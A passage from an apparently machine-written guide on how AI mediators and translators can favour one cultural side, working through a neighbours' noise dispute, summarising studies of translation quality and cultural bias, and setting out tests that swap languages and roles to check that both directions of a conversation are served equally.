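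The language an AI mediator uses can also bias it towards one side. Kim and Fong, a mediator and an executive coach, warn in *Culture-Conscious AI for Conflict Resolution Coaching* that almost all AI platforms have a "cultural accent". They cite a study in which ChatGPT gave more weight to relationships and context when users wrote in Chinese than in English. A system that talks to the host in one language and the nurse in another might therefore treat different solutions as fair in each conversation. It would be safer to draft one proposal and translate it for both. Kim and Fong also recommend asking someone who knows the culture to check the result.

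### What simulated cultures can show

Another way to avoid favouring one side is to calculate a compromise. The simulated cultures of Zhang and colleagues negotiated until neither could improve its score alone, a point that game theorists call an equilibrium. Each gave weights to its principles, and in every round it looked for a new one that would raise this score:

U = α × consistency + β × acceptance + γ × novelty

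Consistency is similarity to the culture's original position, acceptance is similarity to the other side's current position, and novelty rewards saying something new. The ratio α:β:γ was 5:5:2.

One question was whether leaders should publicly criticise another country's immigration policy when it affects their own citizens. The English-speaking model answered yes and the African-Islamic one answered no. In an ordinary debate, the African-Islamic model switched to yes. Under the new procedure, both gave most weight to respect for sovereignty (0.62 and 0.61), with human rights as a secondary concern.

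Zhang and colleagues report that, across all topics, their procedure increased acceptance in 84% of cases, compared with about 40% for the alternatives. But their measure of acceptance is odd because it scores how surprising each model finds the other's answer and counts a smaller gap between the two scores as progress. If the scores went from 12 and 20 to 30 and 31, the gap would shrink from 8 to 1, although each model would find the other's answer more surprising than before.

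The models also simulate their cultures only roughly. On Hofstede's dimensions, which should run from about 0 to 100, the Danish model scored −61.6 for power distance, and the Russian model scored 0 for power distance and 110 for individualism. Even a perfect simulation could not make commitments on the host's behalf. The experiment is most useful as a warning about the mediator, since a system that lets two models debate a fair solution may settle on one that reflects American norms.

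### Settling the neighbours' dispute in four moves

The host and the nurse need to agree on what happens on Saturday nights, even if they disagree about what makes a good neighbour.

**Restating each norm.** The mediator privately asks the host and the nurse what each expects and why, then reads its summary back to her for correction. The host explains that in her family guests stay as long as they like, and that hinting they should leave would insult them. The nurse explains that neighbours should keep quiet after ten without being asked. Once each woman has approved her own summary, the mediator shows it to the other. The mediator does not mention their countries, because neither woman represents hers.

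**Separating the norm from the accusation.** The nurse's last note complained of noise until 1:20, accused the host of making it on purpose, and ended, "You people have no respect." The mediator cannot take back a note the host has already read, but it can deal with each part differently.

| Part of the note | What it is | What the mediator does |
|---|---|---|
| There was noise until 1:20 | A fact to check | Asks the host what was happening at that time |
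| Neighbours should be quiet after ten | A norm | Keeps the wording that the nurse approved |
| The host did it on purpose | A guess about motive | Asks the nurse why she thinks so, and lets the host answer |
| "You people have no respect" | An insult | Asks the nurse whether she stands by it or wants to put it another way |

The host says she turned the music off at midnight. At 1:20 her relatives were saying goodbye on the stairs, outside the nurse's bedroom. She did not know anyone could hear them.

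The AI should look for an act that both norms permit. The new fact makes this easier, because the nurse objects to the noise, not the guests.

| Act | Host's norm | Nurse's norm |
|---|---|---|
| The guests go home at ten | forbids | permits |
| The dinners continue as before | permits | forbids |
| The music stops at ten, and the guests stay, talk quietly and say goodbye inside the flat | permits | permits |

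The mediator should ask both neighbours for ideas before it offers its own, since people may defer to suggestions from a machine that seems neutral. If it proposes the last option, it can present it to both at the same time, as its own idea, so that neither appears to have given in. It should also ask whether the noise affects anyone else in the building.

**Settle conduct without settling values.** The mediator writes down only what each of them will do:

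> On Saturdays the music stops at ten. Guests may stay as long as they like, talk quietly, and say goodbye inside the flat. If the nurse hears noise after ten, she will text the host, who will deal with it. Three times a year the host may play music until midnight, with a week's notice. Both will review these terms in six weeks.

These terms don't describe either woman as right or respectful. The host may apologise for the noise on the stairs, but the agreement doesn't depend on it. Terms like these would not be appropriate if either woman had threatened the other.

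The nurse might sign the agreement and add that decent neighbours wouldn't need a written rule. CC-Mediation's labelling model would probably label that remark Defense and record no progress, even though she may sleep through the next Saturday. Ryan and Mia, by contrast, reached Acceptance without agreeing to do anything. If the goodbyes on the stairs continue, the neighbours can revisit that term at the review without arguing about respect again.

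## Testing whether the intermediary serves both sides equally

The host and the nurse can judge at their six-week review whether their agreement has worked, but neither reads both languages, so they can't tell whether the mediator translated one of them less faithfully than the other. The operator has to test for that before anyone relies on the system.

The two sides can get unequal results even when the intermediary serves them equally. A supplier with one customer will usually get a worse price than a supplier with ten, whoever translates for him. The test should look for disadvantages that the intermediary itself creates, for example by distorting the supplier's messages more often than the buyer's, or by proposing different terms when he writes in a different language.

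### Why translation scores miss social failures

Developers usually score translations with automatic metrics, which rate one sentence at a time, mostly on whether it keeps the original meaning. These metrics can miss tone. Haznitrama and Oh give an example from an Indonesian film, in which a character says, roughly, "Zhiya, we can't change what happened in the past." The line needed warmth. Google Translate's Korean version keeps the meaning but is cold and formal. CometKiwi, a model that predicts how people would rate a translation, still scored it 0.895, among the top quarter.

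Haznitrama and Oh instead had a model write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each message. Semantic questions ask whether facts and quantities survive. Pragmatic questions ask whether a request still works as a request, in a natural tone. Cultural-social questions cover honorifics, face and the relationship between the speakers. A message's pass rate is the share of its criteria that the translation meets:

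p = criteria met ÷ all criteria

The Korean line met 2 of its 23 criteria, so p = 2 ÷ 23, or about 0.09. A system's overall score is the plain average of p over 5,624 scenarios.

The score is better for comparing systems on the same checklist than for measuring harm. A score of 0.09 doesn't mean that the listener received 9% of the message. On average, only about 18% of the criteria are semantic, so a translation that kept the whole meaning and got nothing else right would score about 0.18. One cold verb ending can also make a translation fail several related questions.

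Haznitrama and Oh tested ten systems in all 12 directions between Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. Every system did worse on pragmatic criteria than on semantic ones, and worse still on cultural-social ones. The table shows the average pass rates across the ten systems, after grouping similar criteria.

| Translating into | Semantic | Pragmatic | Cultural-social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 85% | 72% | 68% |
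| Indonesian | 84% | 75% | 66% |
| Korean | 83% | 67% | 56% |
| Arabic | 70% | 57% | 51% |

Three of the ten were dedicated translation systems that received only the raw sentence, so their trouble with tone may come partly from having no information about who was speaking to whom.

For the two strongest systems, the standard metrics had almost no relation to the checklist scores. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations, 10.7% of those in the top quarter by CometKiwi score had a checklist pass rate of 0.6 or less, while 62% of those in the bottom quarter had a pass rate of 0.9 or more. An operator who sent only translations with low CometKiwi scores to a human reviewer would mostly be paying to review good ones.

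### When one direction is worse than the other

Bengali was the hardest of the four languages to translate from but one of the easier ones to translate into. Arabic was the reverse. Haznitrama and Oh suggest that the systems struggle to understand Bengali and to adapt messages for Arabic speakers. Both weaknesses affect a message from a Bengali speaker to an Arabic speaker. If the two effects are additive, Haznitrama and Oh's figures imply a pass rate roughly 30 points lower from Bengali into Arabic than from Arabic into Bengali.

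A better brief can raise the average pass rate while widening the gap between target languages. On difficult scenarios, the full brief that Haznitrama and Oh tested raised the overall pass rate by about 15 points. Translations into Korean gained 20.3 points, but those into Arabic, which had started lowest, gained only 9.5. The gap between the best-served and worst-served target languages grew from 22.5 to 26.3 points.

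Smaller models may also have a larger quality gap between the two directions of translation. Yuan and colleagues had a model score translations of passages from novels on a seven-point scale. A small version of Qwen2.5 scored 4.31 from Russian into Chinese and 3.30 from Chinese into Russian, whereas the largest version they tested scored 4.85 and 4.70. The passages differed between directions, which may account for some of the small model's gap, but both models translated the same passages, so this can't explain why the gap nearly disappeared in the larger one. An operator who switches to a smaller model to save money should retest both directions.

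### How far to trust a model as judge

In Haznitrama and Oh's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the checklists, marked the answers and was also one of the ten systems under test. They found no sign that it favoured its own translations. They also stress-tested three candidate judges, for example by rewording questions, planting errors in translations, and reversing questions so that the right answer changed from yes to no. Reversal cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 96.6% to 38.6%, which suggests that it tended to answer yes whatever the question. Gemini's accuracy fell by only 6.1 points. GPT-5.4 caught more of the planted errors than Gemini (90% compared with 81%) but did worse on reversed questions.

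Native speakers agreed with Gemini on 75.4% of the items they checked, about as often as they agreed with each other, but the disagreements were not spread evenly. Haznitrama and Oh used the human ratings to estimate the pass rates that human judges would have given.

| Translating into | Pass rate from the model judge | Estimate from human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| Bengali | 69.6% | 81.4% |
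| Indonesian | 70.0% | 83.8% |
| Korean | 61.2% | 80.0% |

Korean speakers get clearly worse service than Bengali speakers according to the model's marks, but almost the same service according to the human estimate, which also puts Arabic speakers much further behind everyone else. A judge that is stricter in one language than another can therefore hide a real gap or create a false one. However, the human raters knew only the target language and could not see the original, so they may have passed fluent translations that had changed the meaning.

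Yuan and colleagues found that a model judge agreed more closely with people when it also saw a professional translation of the same passage. An operator can supply such translations for a few hundred test messages, but not for live conversations.

The listeners in the checklist study were also small models, one for each of the four languages. They replied to the translations, and the judge saw their replies. They sometimes dropped the role and refused to answer, in up to 12.6% of Bengali replies for one system, but excluding those replies changed the overall pass rate by only 0.3 points. A bigger problem is that a model's sensible reply to a cold sentence does not show how a person would have felt about it.

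Scores from longer simulated conversations also need caution. The better systems scored 92% to 94% per turn in six-turn conversations, far above their scores on single messages. When Haznitrama and Oh marked the same opening turns with both kinds of checklist, the conversation checklists gave scores 22 to 24 points higher. This check covered only five conversations per system, but the difference is reason enough to use equally strict checklists when comparing two directions.

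### An AI partner that helped Americans more

Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025), in *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans*, tested real people instead of simulated ones. They recruited 316 people from the United States and 289 from Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua. Each person discussed a contested issue, such as abortion or the death penalty, for 10 to 15 rounds in their own language with a version of Llama, an open model from Meta.

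The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots. One presented the arguments that different groups in the participant's own country make, another did the same for a different country, and the third persistently defended one side. Participants answered questions about intercultural empathy before and after the chat, and rated the replies with emojis during it.

The benefit for Americans was indirect. Those who talked to the chatbot presenting another country's arguments reacted more positively during the conversation, and people who reacted more positively showed more empathy afterwards (b = 0.038, 95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.073). There was a similar indirect effect through satisfaction with the chatbot (b = 0.053, standard error 0.021). For Latin Americans, the corresponding figures were 0.013 and −0.001, neither distinguishable from zero.

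These effects are small. The researchers randomised the chatbots but not people's enjoyment of them, so someone who was already becoming more open to other cultures might have enjoyed the conversation more for that reason. Going by the standard errors, the difference between the groups (0.038 versus 0.013) could easily be chance, though the difference in the satisfaction path probably isn't.

Villanueva and colleagues attribute the contrast to gaps in the model's cultural knowledge. Latin Americans labelled replies "disrespectful" more often (p = 0.043), and one Brazilian compared a reply to an essay for the national school-leaving exam. The researchers note that only about 5% of the training data was not in English, and that neither using people's native language nor telling the model to represent their country solved the problem. They did not vary the training data, so their explanation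 is plausible but unproven. Llama may instead have written worse Spanish and Portuguese than English. Either way, an average over all 605 people would have hidden the fact that one group got less out of the conversations.

### Western defaults in writing suggestions

An intermediary can also serve one side worse by making its members sound like the other side. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking a boss for leave. Some had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, and the rest wrote without them.

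The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. The model adapted its suggestions once the writer had typed something recognisably Indian. In a typical task, Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans accepted 19%.

When people wrote with AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (measured as cosine similarity between text embeddings, where 1 means they point in the same direction). Agarwal and colleagues then compared texts by people using AI with texts by people from the other country writing alone. The suggestions moved Indians' writing towards Americans' unaided style more than they moved Americans' writing towards Indians' (effect sizes of 0.22 and 0.12, both small).

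A simple classifier trained to guess which country a writer came from was right 90.6% of the time when writers worked without AI and 83.5% when they used it. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the AI-assisted emails, so little was left to distinguish the two groups. This matters for an intermediary because the emails mentioned no festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country.

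The statistics probably look more certain than they are, because only 53 people wrote the 2,784 pairs of texts used in the comparison without AI. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) reports that, with some models, this kind of similarity score rises merely because texts get longer. That is unlikely to explain the result here, since the texts in all four groups were of similar length.

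*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, used newer models, and asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write to a supervisor in their own language. Each person wrote one email alone, one from a direct AI draft and one from an indirect AI draft. The researchers counted signs of indirectness and softening, such as apologies, per 100 words.

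Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer of these per 100 words with the direct draft than when writing alone, and Americans used 4.9 more with the indirect draft. Drafts in the style of a person's own culture had little effect. The influence therefore works in both directions, and an American using an assistant with Japanese habits could also lose her own voice.

That result partly reflects how much of the draft people kept. On average, more than 85% of the words in a finished email came from the draft, so the emails ended up close to it, and the people who started furthest from it moved most. Sakai and colleagues also chose the drafts because they contrasted strongly. Ordinary drafts might shift people less, but people relied on the drafts so heavily that it is worth checking what a system offers each side by default.

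### A plan for testing both sides

A test needs raters from both cultures, because they can answer different questions. People who share the sender's background can say whether she meant to be blunt, and people who share the recipient's can say how the translation comes across. Checking that the translation keeps the meaning takes someone fluent in both languages. Haznitrama and Oh could not find such people for every translation direction, so an operator may have to pay professional interpreters to check meaning and recruit ordinary speakers to judge tone.

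The operator can mix unlabelled human translations into the set each group rates, then compare how far the system falls short of them in each group. Comparing the two groups' scores for the system directly can mislead, since some raters are stricter than others. If Korean readers give the system 5.0 and the human translator 5.2, while English readers give the system 5.6 and the human translator 6.4, the English readers are getting the worse service despite their higher scores.

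For a mediator or negotiator, the most revealing test is to run the same case with the languages swapped. Suppose a late delivery has cost $1,000 and an AI mediator proposes how to divide the bill. These figures are invented:

| Supplier writes in | Buyer writes in | Supplier's proposed share |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | English | $600 |
| English | Korean | $400 |

Whoever writes in Korean pays $600, so using that language costs them $200. If the supplier had paid $600 both times, the mediator would be treating him as more responsible, which the facts might justify. The operator should run each version many times, because a model's proposals vary, and should also test the effect of swapping the names and who speaks first. Native speakers should write both versions from the same list of facts, since a literal translation of a Korean complaint may read oddly in English. The bargaining agents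 conceded different amounts in English and Korean despite identical target prices, which shows that this test can detect differences between languages.

The test should also swap the parties' roles. If the buyer complains in one run, the supplier should complain in another, with equally strong evidence.

To find added or lost commitments, one interpreter can list every fact, promise, condition, refusal and admission in the original while another does the same for the translation. They should compare lists only after both are finished. The operator should count additions and losses separately for each direction. To test the interpreters, the operator should also plant some errors, such as deleting "if the figures arrive by 4 p.m." or inserting an admission of carelessness. If the interpreters find eight of every ten planted errors, the true number of errors is probably about a quarter higher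 than the number they report.

The sample has to be large enough to catch rare errors. If 300 randomly chosen messages contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The test needs 300 messages in each direction for each kind of conversation.

The test cases should include people unlike their country's average, such as a Japanese manager who writes two-line emails and an American who apologises for everything. The operator can run each case with the person's nationality in the brief, without it, and with the wrong one. If the system still pads every message to the Japanese manager after she has sent five curt emails, it is adapting to her nationality instead of to how she writes. The test should also include informal language, because Haznitrama and Oh found that casual Arabic was a particular weak point. People who write to friends in Arabic may therefore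 get worse service than people who write to officials.

Finally, the operator needs to test the intermediary with real users, starting with conversations where a mistake would do little harm and with a human interpreter on call. After each conversation, the operator can ask each person privately what they agreed to and what the other person wanted, then compare the two accounts. Reported satisfaction is weaker evidence, because some people will praise a bad conversation out of politeness.

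The trial should also record how much work each side does and how much help it gets. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, but the Indians accepted more suggestions to achieve this and altered suggestions in more of their texts. CIRANO showed its cultural warnings to only one speaker, and CC-Mediation's metrics followed only one speaker's progress, so neither would have shown how well the other speaker was served.

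### A good average that hides unequal service

Suppose an operator tests a translator on 1,000 messages between the buyer's company and the supplier. The buyer's staff write much more than the supplier does. The operator will accept a changed fact or commitment in at most 5% of routine messages.

| Direction | Messages | Messages with a changed fact or commitment | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer to supplier | 800 | 8 | 1% |
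| Supplier to buyer | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| **Both** | **1,000** | **32** | **3.2%** |

The system passes when judged by the overall figure, even though it distorts the supplier's messages 12 times as often as the buyer's. If each side sends 20 messages in a negotiation and errors are independent, the chance that at least one message is distorted is 18% for the buyer and 92% for the supplier.

Suppose most of the intermediary's errors in relaying a supplier's messages are dropped conditions. He writes, "We can deliver by the fifth if the steel arrives on time," and the buyer reads, "We can deliver by the fifth." When the steel is late, she thinks he has broken a promise. The error harms her planning too, but he gets the blame.

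The average can even improve while his service stays the same. If the buyer's staff wrote twice as many messages, with the same 1% error rate, the overall rate would fall to 2.2%. The operator should therefore set an error limit that each direction must meet separately, and should not close the gap by making the better direction worse.

### Failures that should block use

Some failures are serious enough that the operator should not deploy the system for that purpose without fixing them first. Others are manageable if a qualified person checks the affected messages.

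| What the test finds | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| Either direction exceeds its limit for changed doses, diagnoses, refusals, prices or promises | Block that use |
| The system reveals something that one party told it in confidence | Block all use |
| The system carries on after someone asks for a human, or when someone is in danger | Block all use |
| Proposed terms depend on which language a party writes in | Block negotiation and mediation, but consider translation separately |
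| Raters from the two cultures disagree about whether a message is rude | Have a person review similar messages |
| The system often misses irony or casual speech in one language | Warn both parties and have a person review messages with serious consequences |
| There are too few test cases for a language pair or group of users | Have a person review every important message until there are enough |

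The limits should depend on the stakes. A 5% error rate might be tolerable for delivery times but not for medicine doses. An intermediary that passes these tests still needs any human review the law requires.

A system that works in only one direction may still be useful for appointment reminders that need no reply. It isn't suitable for a conversation, because the hospital wouldn't understand the patient's replies.

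Human review should not excuse a high error rate. In the supplier's case, a reviewer who reads only the English sees a clear and polite promise to deliver by the fifth. To notice the missing condition, she has to read the Korean as well, which means doing the translator's job herself.
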